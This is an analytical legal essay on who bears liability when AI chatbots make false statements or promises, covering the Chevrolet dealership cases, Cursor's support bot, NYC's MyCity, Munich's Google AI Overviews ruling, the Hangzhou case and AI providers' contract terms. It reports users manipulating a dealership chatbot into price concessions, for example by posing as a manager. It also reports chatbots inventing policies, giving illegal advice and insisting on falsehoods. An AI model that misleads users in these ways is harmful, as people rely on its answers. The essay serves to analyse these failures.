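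A buyer would also have to show that the chatbot appeared to have the power to make the sale. Under the rule of apparent authority, a company must honour a deal made by someone it allowed to appear authorised, even if it secretly told that person not to make such deals. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot strictly be an agent, but a court could still ask what the dealer had led its customers to expect. A chatbot that answers questions about cars appears to have less authority than one that quotes a final price and takes a deposit.

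Even if the chatbot's reply was an offer, Bakke could not have enforced it. Common-law courts do not let buyers take advantage of an offer they know is a mistake. In an English case from 1939, a seller had offered hare skins at a price per pound, although the parties had always negotiated by the piece. The buyer must have noticed the mistake, so he could not hold the seller to the offer. Bakke's price of one dollar for a new car was a much more obvious mistake.

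Smaller discounts are harder to dismiss. The Decoder reports that another user, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and got the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax down from $18,633 to $17,300. His deception would defeat any claim he made. But an honest customer who bargained the chatbot down to the same price would have no reason to suspect a mistake, because a 7 percent discount on a used car is plausible.

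The dealer would then need the broader defence that succeeded in *Donovan v. RRL Corp*. In that case, a newspaper mixed up two cars and advertised a Jaguar for $25,995 instead of the $37,995 the seller wanted. Brian Donovan, unaware of the error, offered to pay the advertised price. The court held that the parties had made a contract but allowed the seller to cancel it. The seller had made a mistake about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously harmed it, it did not bear the risk of such a mistake, and enforcing the contract would have been unconscionable, or grossly unfair. The seller had not checked the proofs, but ordinary carelessness does not rule out this defence.

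A dealer whose chatbot gave away $1,333 would probably fail on the last condition, since a loss of that size is hardly unconscionable. It could also fail on the condition about risk. Under the American rule the court applied, a party bears the risk if it knows that it has only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treats that knowledge as sufficient. The Jaguar dealer did not know that anything was wrong with its advertisement, whereas a company that lets a language model quote prices without checking them has had plenty of warning that models produce false information.

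The court also discussed an older distinction between clerical errors and errors of judgment. Someone held to a clerical error must perform an agreement they never intended to make, whereas someone who judged badly gets the bargain they chose. If a model copies $18,633 from the price list as $8,633, the error looks clerical. If the dealer told the model to bargain and it bargained badly, the error is much more like poor judgment, and the dealer should probably have to honour the price.

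### Contracts that no employee has read

The dealer could not have defended itself by saying that none of its staff had seen the conversation. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, lets a person make a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts without anyone reviewing each step. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* is one state's version of the rule. The Act's drafters reasoned that the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. They left offer, acceptance and mistake to ordinary contract law, so a chatbot's reply is not automatically a contract.

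The section gives the example of a person who takes an action knowing, or having reason to know, that it will make the program complete the transaction. Clicking "buy" in an online shop clearly fits this example, but it is doubtful whether typing "do we have a deal?" to a chatbot that cannot take money or reserve a car does. A deployer that connects its chatbot to its order system therefore makes the chatbot's promises easier to enforce.

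The Act treats customers' errors more generously than companies' errors. Someone who makes an error when dealing with a program can undo the transaction if the program gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. The company cannot remove this right in its terms. A company whose program makes the error has no equivalent right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

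That law is harder to apply when programs deal with each other, because no human knows about the contract when it is made. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had set its software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange had too few orders to show a normal price. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's systems left the exchange with hardly any orders and triggered automatic purchases of ether for other customers at the best available price. That was B2C2's offer of about 10 bitcoin, far above ether's market value. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

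Most of the judges upheld the contracts. Nobody had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges considered what Boonen had known between writing the program and the trades. B2C2 could have lost if Boonen had realised that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept that price and had set out to profit from it. But the court accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. One judge dissented because he thought Quoine should be able to undo the trades, since any human trader who saw them would have recognised a fundamental mistake, as Boonen did the next morning.

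The majority's approach suits programs that always give the same output for the same input, because the programmer's expectations then reveal something about each trade. But a language model's developers know nothing about a particular dealer's prices. For a chatbot, the deployer's knowledge would be more relevant, because the deployer wrote the prompt and supplied the price list.

The Tahoe case does not raise this difficulty, because Bakke was present and knew the price was absurd. The Singapore approach will become more important as customers start sending AI agents to bargain with companies' chatbots. If a customer tells an agent to look for chatbots that will agree to absurd prices, a court could treat that instruction as evidence that the customer meant to exploit mistakes, even if the customer never saw the conversation.

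A newer model law expressly covers unpredictable software. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but the law applies only in countries that enact it. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) suggests in its guide to the law considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a company's chatbot, the deployer is normally the answer to all three. The law does not affect any claim the deployer may have against its supplier.

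An optional article would let a company disown an action if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Bakke obviously knew, but a dealer whose chatbot made the same promise today might fail the first condition, because the publicity in 2023 showed deployers that users try such tricks. This would matter little in practice, since the article leaves the ordinary law of mistake in place, and Bakke's knowledge would probably defeat the claim under that law.

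Businesses can also agree in advance on how to treat unexpected output. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this, but only for contracts between businesses. The chatbot promise that has attracted the most attention in court came from a model maker's own chatbot, which offered to pay a user in Hangzhou 100,000 yuan.

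### Cursor's login rule and New York's business advice

Many chatbot errors never reach a court. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool made by the company Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. When they wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that this was due to a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that no such policy existed and that Sam was a chatbot. Some users cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologised. A software fault that affected slow connections apparently caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

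Sam's reply announced a restriction, so it contained no promise that a customer would want to enforce. A company usually cannot restrict a subscription by mentioning a new rule in a support email, so customers kept whatever rights their contracts gave them. Someone who cancelled and paid more for a competing tool could have claimed the difference as a loss caused by a careless false statement. The cancellations probably cost Anysphere more than any damages would have.

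New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in October 2023 to inform business owners about local rules, could have caused much larger losses. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot told owners they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The chatbot also said that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which the law allows only in rare circumstances.

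| | Cursor | MyCity |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | not named in either report | Microsoft supplied the AI service |
| Integrator | none named | Nuvalence worked with the city |
| Deployer's response | apologised, refunded the developer who had raised the problem and labelled AI replies | kept the chatbot online, strengthened the warnings, corrected some answers and apparently limited the questions |
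| Who bore the cost | Anysphere lost subscribers; customers lost time | taxpayers paid for the chatbot; businesses bore the risk of following its advice |
| What became of it | it went on answering support emails first, now with a label | the city took it down by 4 February 2026 |

Neither Goldman nor Slashdot mentions a lawsuit against Anysphere, and The Markup mentions none against the city. MyCity's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it went offline only when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings. Building the chatbot's foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The wider MyCity system cost $100 million, and the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the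 project and its contracts poorly.

### Wrong advice from a public body

A few weeks before the errors became public, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim was talking about losing the public's trust, but his remark is also roughly true of lawsuits. An airline can choose to honour a refund its chatbot invented, but a city cannot let a restaurant keep its waiters' tips, because the money belongs to the waiters and no official has the power to suspend the law. A restaurant that had followed MyCity's advice would still owe the waiters their tips.

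American courts have long been reluctant to hold governments to their agents' mistakes. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agent told farmers that their wheat was insured, although a regulation excluded most of it. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover for the excluded wheat, because anyone dealing with the government must know the limits of its agents' authority. New York's highest court ruled similarly in *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), allowing the city to revoke a permit it had mistakenly issued for a building that was too tall, even though much of the construction was complete.

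The restaurant could sue the city for negligence to try to recover its loss. In New York, it would normally have to show that the city owed it a special duty, beyond its duty to the general public. An answer to one restaurant's question about its own staff is better evidence of such a duty than a leaflet would be, but the chatbot was open to everybody and its users were probably anonymous.

Wrong advice may be more useful as a defence against punishment. American courts sometimes refuse to convict a person who reasonably relied on an official statement that their conduct was legal. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply counts as an official statement. MyCity's warning not to treat its answers as legal advice would make this defence harder to argue.

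Other countries are less strict. In Germany, an authority's promise to issue a permit generally binds the authority only if the promise is in writing, but people can claim damages when officials carelessly give them false information. Where people can neither enforce a promise nor claim damages, a chatbot leaves them worse off than it may appear. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Fortune (2024) that when cities replace a person with a chatbot, they lose accountability and get nothing in return.

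### When a warning protects the company

A warning can protect a company by changing what a reasonable customer would believe, or by serving as a contract term that excludes liability. Consumer law restricts the second use much more than the first.

A warning changes what customers believe only if it gives them useful information. "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a chat window applies equally to every answer, so the broadband customer cannot tell which ones to check. If the company displayed "This assistant cannot waive fees. Your exit fee is shown in your account" beside an answer about cancellation, it would be much harder for her to claim she reasonably relied on the answer. The notice would also help show that the reply was not an offer.

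An organization can undermine its own warnings. New York promoted its chatbot as a source of "trusted information" while warning that its answers might be wrong. After the first reports, the city told users to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A business owner who read both the warning and that answer would reasonably have been confused, and a court might not let a private company rely on the warning alone.

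An exclusion of liability has no effect unless it is part of the contract. A notice shown only after the customer signs up usually comes too late, unless she agrees to it separately. By 2026, visitors to MyCity had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, which is better evidence of agreement than a line of small print.

A term may not bind a consumer even if she has accepted it. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes terms that limit a trader's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. A clause under which none of a chatbot's promises bind the company has much the same effect. It would be especially hard to defend if the company had closed its telephone line and left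 customers with only the chatbot.

British law is stricter still for services. Under section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to sign up or making a later decision about the service. If the broadband customer lived in England and cancelled because of the chatbot's answer, she could argue that the answer had become part of her contract. She would not need to prove carelessness or show that the chatbot's statement was a promise.

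The company cannot exclude this rule in its general terms, but the Act takes account of anything the company told her on the same occasion that qualified the statement. A warning in the chat window can therefore help the company, though it is uncertain how general that warning may be. "This applies only to addresses outside our network" clearly qualifies an answer about fees, but "Any answer may be wrong" cancels the answer altogether. If such a general warning were enough, every trader could avoid the rule by displaying one.

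Warnings are also a weak defence when a consumer association asks a court to prohibit misleading answers. A prominent warning would have given the German clinic a better argument than the public's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes, but it would not have helped if patients were still likely to book because of a false title. Business customers, who were MyCity's main audience, generally get less protection against unfair terms than consumers do.

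A company that relies on a warning must also prove its wording, much as Air Canada needed to produce its tariff. New York rewrote its notice within days of the first report. A deployer that revises its notice should keep dated copies of the page, because both the company and the customer can rely only on the version the customer saw.

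## Model makers that answer in their own name: Munich and Hangzhou

A company that rents its AI model can argue that somebody else built the part that failed. Google could not argue this about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, and neither could the Chinese company whose chatbot promised a user 100,000 yuan. Both companies had developed the AI and offered it to the public themselves, but only Google lost in court.

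### How Google's AI confused several companies

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions, ignoring letters and changing its name to be harder to identify. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, a new search produced a different text, which mentioned bills for "Premium Gold packages" after telephone calls that many customers could not remember.

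Much of this concerned other companies. The first source Google listed was a law firm's warning unrelated to the publisher. The first overview also named a company belonging to the publisher, and both complained through their lawyers on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

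On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) granted an interim injunction barring Google from repeating eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Google must also pay 80 percent of the court costs.

The court refused to ban two further claims. It did not think the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector was damaging enough to make Google prove it. It said neither overview claimed that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, which is odd because the last sentence of the first overview describes a "known scheme" for doing so.

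### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

Under German law, a person whose reputation suffers can demand that whoever directly caused the infringement stop it, even if nobody was careless. Someone who only contributed to it is liable in fewer circumstances, usually after failing to check a complaint. Courts normally treat search engines as contributors because they help people find what others have written.

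The Munich judges treated Google more like an author. Unlike a list of links, its AI had answered the question, arranged the answer under its own headings and added advice. Above all, the overview contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages, and no website had connected the publishers with the other companies. The court attributed these statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

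The invented connection is the better reason, because nobody else had made that statement. If it was anyone's, it was Google's. The argument from wording and structure applies much more widely, since every AI summary uses its own words. The court still relied on it for some of the claims. Google had pointed to real customer reviews that complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges replied that Google had adopted such complaints by turning them into its own statements, and that anonymous reviews did not prove them true.

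This could affect any company whose chatbot summarises reviews. "Several customers report that their orders never arrived" may be a fair description of what people wrote, but if the chatbot says "This shop does not deliver", it is making a factual claim that the company may have to prove.

Google's freedom of expression argument also had little success. Some of the banned statements were opinions, which German law protects even when they are harsh or unreasonable. But the court gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing them because an algorithm had produced them and no person at Google held them. The opinions also rested on false facts.

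### Why Google could not use the protections for hosts and search engines

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies that store other people's content, as long as they do not know it is illegal. LG München I held that this protection did not apply because Google had done more than store content.

German judges have also developed a protection for search engines. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after a specific complaint about an infringement that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people cannot use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a search engine cannot investigate pages whose authors it does not know.

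Neither reason persuaded the Munich judges in the case of AI Overviews. People can still find pages through ordinary links without the summary, and Google can check a summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages its AI used. The Federal Court's 2013 ruling on autocomplete suggestions did not help Google either, because a suggestion only completes the user's question, while an overview answers it.

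The court also worried that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the law firm, whose warning had never mentioned them. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, it could leave up any false statement that took some effort to check.

It is less certain that Google is liable before anyone complains. The judges said one might consider requiring a complaint first. But the publishers had complained twice and Google had not compared the text with its sources, so it would have lost under that rule too. A higher court could uphold the injunction on this narrower ground, which the Aachen court chose in September.

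### Why the links did not help

Google argued that sensible users could see from the links that the overview summarised other people's pages, could check those pages, and knew not to trust AI blindly.

The court accepted that users might be able to check the overview, but held that a false statement does not become lawful because further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. If a headline makes a complete and false claim, the publisher cannot rely on a correction inside the paper, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made a complete claim, and nothing in its text suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be little use if readers had to open every link to verify it.

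A clear warning inside the text might have improved Google's position, but probably not by much. It would caution readers, but the publishers would still lose customers if some readers ignored it or decided to avoid any company that might be a scam.

### The Berlin decision and Google's appeal

Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court took a very different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), a seller of branded perfumes sued for trademark infringement and unfair competition after Google's AI named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers.

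The Berlin judges rejected both claims. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The judges found that Google only summarised what others had published, in a new format for search results, and that users would understand this even without links. In their view, Google did not determine what the summary said. The unfair competition claim failed because Google and the perfume company were not competitors.

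Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reconciles them by asking whether the output looks like a presentation of search results or an independent statement. The perfume texts largely repeated the search results, whereas the Munich overview contained an invented connection and advice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees a more serious disagreement and prefers the Berlin approach, partly because a company responsible for every generated answer may suppress too much.

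The results are compatible, because a perfume company can lose a trademark case for reasons that have nothing to do with defamation. The reasoning is not easy to reconcile, because the Munich judges held that Google alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges held that it had no decisive influence on the content. Both descriptions are partly true. Nobody at Google chose the sentence about the publisher, but Google built the system that produced it and could change how that system used its sources. If influence meant choosing each sentence, no company would be responsible for what a language model writes. The Berlin judges probably did not intend this, since they were applying a test for the use of trademarks. They also did not have to decide what Google must do after a complaint, because the perfume company had expressly left that question out of its case.

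Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal. In *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026), a spokesperson said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general. There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December. The publishers can enforce the injunction in the meantime. Under German procedure, an appeal against an interim injunction ends at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could decide the question only if the parties also fought a full lawsuit.

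### The campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025, the user in the Hangzhou case, surnamed Liang, asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university while looking up admissions for a younger relative. It described a campus that did not exist, and he called it a liar. According to Huanqiu's *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判* (2026), its replies repeated that the campus was real. They also included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and a statement that he could sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The replies acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's official admissions information. He then sued in that court, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed and operated the chatbot.

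The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, probably because most of the press coverage appeared late that month. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had already taken effect, which rules out January. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* also places the dismissal in December.

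### Why the promise did not count

A declaration of intent is a statement by which somebody shows that they want to create a legal obligation. The court gave four reasons why the chatbot's promise was not one, which 宋 and 吴 (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, set out:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to express its own intentions.
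- Neither common opinion nor business custom gave the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what its AI generated.

The chatbot's lack of legal personality is a much weaker reason than the other three. A ticket machine is not a legal person either, but the railway has to honour the tickets it sells, because the railway set the machine up to sell them. The chatbot's developer, by contrast, set up a program to answer general questions, not to pay users for its mistakes.

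The user also had a weak claim to have relied on the promise, because he had already told the chatbot that the campus did not exist. Someone who believed such a promise would present a harder case. Sixth Tone mentions a security guard whose poetry an AI offered to sign for 100,000 yuan, proposing a date for the signing. If he had given up paid work to attend, he would have lost money. Under the Hangzhou reasoning, he would still have had no contract unless the company had authorised its AI to buy poetry, and he would have had to show that the company was careless.

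### Why the answer was a service and not a product

If the chatbot's answers had counted as a product, the user would not have had to prove carelessness, because Chinese manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault. The court decided that the answers were a service, noting that China's rules on generative AI use that word. It also reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable standard for inspectors to test it against. The court added that the answers are not usually dangerous in themselves, that the company cannot sufficiently foresee or control them, and that strict liability might overburden the industry.

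A regulator's choice of the word "service" is weak evidence, because the regulator was deciding which companies to supervise, not who should pay for a false answer. The absence of a testable standard is a better argument. An inspector can check whether a kettle leaks, but nobody can list every question people might ask a general-purpose chatbot. The argument about danger depends heavily on the subject, since a wrong answer about a campus is mostly a nuisance, while a wrong dose of medicine can kill.

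The argument about the industry reflects a policy choice, and legislators elsewhere have chosen differently. The European Union, for example, extended product liability to software. Xiao, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, defended the fault-based rule in a comment in 宋 and 吴's report. Xiao thought that strict liability at this stage could slow innovation, while a fault-based rule lets courts raise their standards as the technology improves.

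### No carelessness and no loss

The user complained only of financial loss, so the court asked whether the company had breached a duty of care. It described three duties. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must prominently tell users that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning where important interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate.

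The company had posted notices on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval to improve accuracy, and CTILS adds that it had completed the security filing that Chinese law requires. The court concluded that the company had been careful enough.

General notices may not have been enough, because choosing a university is an important decision for most families and press accounts do not mention a specific warning about admissions. The court apparently regarded the user's question as an ordinary request for information. According to CTILS, the court would demand more of chatbots for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

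The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless. The user said that the false answer had led to a missed opportunity to apply, lost time and legal expenses, but he offered no evidence of any loss. He had spotted the mistake quickly, and the court also found that the answer had not influenced the decision about where to apply.

### Why the two courts reached opposite results

| | Munich | Hangzhou |
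|---|---|---|
| Who sued | companies that the text described | the user who had asked the question |
| What they wanted | an order not to repeat the text | 9,999 yuan in damages |
| Fault | irrelevant | necessary |
| Proof | Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true | the user had to show carelessness, loss and a causal link |
| Notices to users | links to sources did not help | warnings helped to show care |

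These differences probably explain the results better than any disagreement about AI. If the publishers had asked a German court for damages, they would have had to prove intent or negligence. The user would probably have lost in Munich as well, because the invented campus harmed nobody's reputation and he had no loss that a court could compensate.

A defamed company might do better in China than he did. In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, Cheng Xiao (2026) argues that defamatory output is the provider's own act, because the provider shapes it through the training data, the algorithms and the model. A provider therefore cannot wait for a complaint, as a platform can when its users post something defamatory. Cheng, a law professor at Tsinghua University, agrees with the Munich court on this point, but he would still make the provider liable only if it was at fault. The Munich judges treated the words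 as the company's own but did not need to decide whether the company must pay for them.

Cheng welcomed the Hangzhou court's ruling, although his view that providers have substantial control seems to contradict the court. The two positions can be reconciled by distinguishing control over a model's general behaviour from control over a single answer. Better training and retrieval can reduce the share of false answers from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the company still cannot predict which answers will be false. Control over general behaviour is enough to treat the output as the company's own. To award damages, a court also has to ask whether the company used that control with reasonable care.

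It remains unclear how strict a Chinese court would be about defamation. Cheng reads the Hangzhou ruling as making a provider automatically at fault when its AI generates content that the law prohibits, but requiring only reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. A false accusation of fraud could fall under either standard, because it is inaccurate and China's rules on generative AI also forbid providers to infringe other people's reputations.

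Warnings that answers may be wrong also mattered more in Hangzhou than in Munich, because the person who complained in Hangzhou had seen them and so had a reason to check. The publisher in Munich could not rely on such a warning to stop strangers from reading a claim that it runs a scam.

### If a separate deployer had rented the model

The Munich court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and could influence its algorithms. Suppose instead that a price-comparison website rents a model for its chatbot, and the chatbot falsely tells visitors that a broadband company is a known scam. The website introduced the chatbot and offered it to users, but the model's provider has most of the influence over the algorithms.

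The website would probably still be directly liable. It presents the answer as its own, and it can check that answer against the pages or documents it gave the model, as the Munich judges expected Google to do. The Hamm court also found a clinic's practical control over its chatbot sufficient and did not require control over the model.

The provider's position would be much better than Google's. Victims could sue the website, so the concern that they would have nobody to sue would not apply. The provider might still count as a contributor, which under German law is anyone who knowingly helps to cause an infringement and has the legal power to prevent it. But it would then normally be liable only for neglecting a duty to check, most likely after the broadband company had told it about the false statement. Even then, it could argue that the website should correct the answer, because the website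 has the documents and the provider may never have seen them.

The Berlin reasoning could help the comparison website if its chatbot faithfully summarised what others had published. It would do little for a company whose chatbot answers questions about the company's own prices, because customers wouldn't think that such a chatbot was searching the internet for other people's opinions.

In the Hangzhou case, a separate deployer could easily have been worse off than the developer was. If the university had rented the model and put it on its admissions page, and the model had invented the campus there, an applicant would have had every reason to believe it, because a university should know its own campuses. The university could have tested the chatbot against a short list of addresses, so the court's points about unpredictable questions and missing standards would have been much weaker. A general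 notice that AI can make mistakes would have been a poor excuse for getting that list wrong.

The broadband company would also find it harder than the Chinese developer did to disown a promise made by its chatbot. If the company tells the chatbot to handle complaints and offer refunds, it is using the model to express its own intentions, which the developer had not done. A customer offered a €240 refund by that chatbot has better grounds for relying on the offer than someone offered 100,000 yuan by a general-purpose chatbot in the middle of an argument. If the promise binds anyone, it would bind the broadband company, because the model's provider made no offer and is not a party to the customer's contract.

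In China, a company that rents out its model would not necessarily escape its duties as a provider. Cheng notes that the rules on generative AI define a provider broadly enough to include a company that supplies its model through a programming interface, as well as an operator that did not develop the model. A court could therefore apply the Hangzhou duties to both companies. It could sensibly expect warnings from the deployer, which designs the chat window, and a reasonably accurate model from the supplier. The deployer would usually be responsible for retrieval, because it chooses the documents.

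Chinese copyright cases suggest that a supplier's duties would also depend on how much it controls and earns. Courts have held AI platforms liable for helping users infringe the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, according to Liang of Gowling WLG. Users had uploaded pictures of the character to train models, which then generated similar pictures. The platforms could profit from the service and had failed to set reasonable controls, although they had not chosen the uploaded pictures. A provider that rents out its model and ignores repeated reports of the same false answer could face a similar argument.

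## Provider terms of service: who bears the loss by contract

A deployer that has paid for its chatbot's mistake can recover money from the model's provider mainly if their contract allows it. Most deployers accept a provider's standard terms online, and those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft leave nearly the whole cost of a false answer with the deployer.

### The terms in force

OpenAI's general agreement with businesses took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and summarises them with software. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last revised on 13 November, set separate rules for particular products. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and an April 2026 version for the US government have identical wording on accuracy, so that wording very probably applies to other customers too.

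ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* to 17 June 2025 and summarizes the 12 October 2026 version of Google Cloud's terms. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists clarifications to the rules for its AI services on 15 November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of accuracy | none; the service must match its documentation | none | none | none; the service must meet its service-level agreement |
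| Duty to check answers | deployer alone | deployer, with human review where appropriate | deployer; older Workspace terms warn of inaccurate output | deployer is responsible for its application |
| Duty to tell users about AI | for synthetic voices | for consumer chatbots; users must also learn that facts need checking | no passing output off as human work to deceive | yes, so that users are not deceived |
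| Provider's indemnity | intellectual property claims | intellectual property claims | intellectual property claims | intellectual property claims |
| Does it cover a false statement to a customer? | no | no | no | no |
| Deployer's indemnity to the provider | claims about its application or content | claims about its inputs or forbidden uses | claims about its data, application or forbidden uses | claims from high-risk uses, among others |
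| Liability cap | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments |
| Excluded losses | indirect losses, lost profits | indirect losses, lost profits, revenue and goodwill | indirect losses, lost profits and revenue | indirect losses, lost profits |
| Notice of model changes | if an update materially reduces functionality | none | 12 months before a service or important function ends | none for "commercially reasonable changes" |

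OpenAI's entry for the deployer's indemnity is based on the May 2025 agreement. Google's liability cap and excluded losses are long-standing clauses in its cloud terms. Microsoft's cap comes from its standard customer agreement, as reproduced by Law Insider, a database of contract clauses.

### How the clauses work together

To recover for breach of contract, a deployer must show that the provider broke a promise. None of the four providers promises correct answers. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, which would help a deployer if a documented setting did not work. But OpenAI also warns that its models make mistakes, so a single hallucination is unlikely to breach that promise.

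Anthropic's terms also make the deployer responsible for deciding, before it uses or shares outputs, whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. This works well for a company that drafts letters with AI. But a chatbot replies to customers immediately, so its deployer has to do most of the checking before launch, by testing the chatbot and deciding which questions it may answer.

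Companies that deploy Anthropic's models must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This requirement applies even to chatbots that answer billing questions, where few companies would want to display such a notice. A deployer that omits the notice breaches its contract with Anthropic, which gives Anthropic an additional defence.

An indemnity is potentially worth much more than an ordinary claim, because the provider takes over the lawsuit and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the liability cap does not apply. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, the large providers had introduced such protection for AI output by the end of 2023. It covers only intellectual property claims. Google Cloud explains that one of its two indemnities covers claims about the training data and the other covers claims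 about the output. A deployer may therefore get help if its chatbot reproduces a protected song, but not if the chatbot invents a refund policy.

This difference exists because the provider chose the training data and can assess the copyright risk for all its customers together, whereas the cost of a refund the model invented depends on what the deployer sells.

Even the copyright protection is of limited use for chatbots. OpenAI excludes output used in combination with other companies' products, an exclusion that could apply to most chatbots on a deployer's own website. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the deployer's inputs, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally forbid showing preview models' output to third parties, so a public chatbot should not run on one.

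Microsoft's copyright protection depends partly on the system prompt, which the company calls a metaprompt. Microsoft requires deployers who can configure it to apply certain published safeguards. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reads this requirement as applying even to customers who keep the default settings. It also reports that Microsoft removed Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots, from the list of protected products in June 2026 without announcing the change. A deployer therefore has reason to check the list when it renews its subscription.

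The deployer also indemnifies the provider. Suppose the broadband customer sues OpenAI directly because its model generated a false statement that cancelling was free. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the broadband company has to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the claim relates to the company's application. The clause has no exception for errors that the model caused, and no cap applies to these payments. A court might still refuse to apply such a general promise to losses caused by OpenAI's own negligence.

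Anthropic's version is narrower, covering claims related to inputs or to forbidden uses. But inputs include both the system prompt and the user's question, so Anthropic could argue that nearly every claim about a reply relates to an input. Where a failure could kill or seriously injure somebody, Microsoft requires the deployer to cover all claims without a cap, even those alleging that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

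The clearest rule about the deployer's instructions concerns GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that businesses and individuals can build and share. OpenAI makes the builder solely responsible, as between the two of them, for the instructions and any output based on them, however careful the instructions were. A builder who wrote "never invent a refund rule" would be in the same position as one who wrote nothing about refunds.

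A deployer that disputes any of this normally has to go to private arbitration, which both OpenAI and Anthropic require. This may be one reason courts have said much less about deployers and their providers than about deployers and their customers.

### The customer and the firms in between

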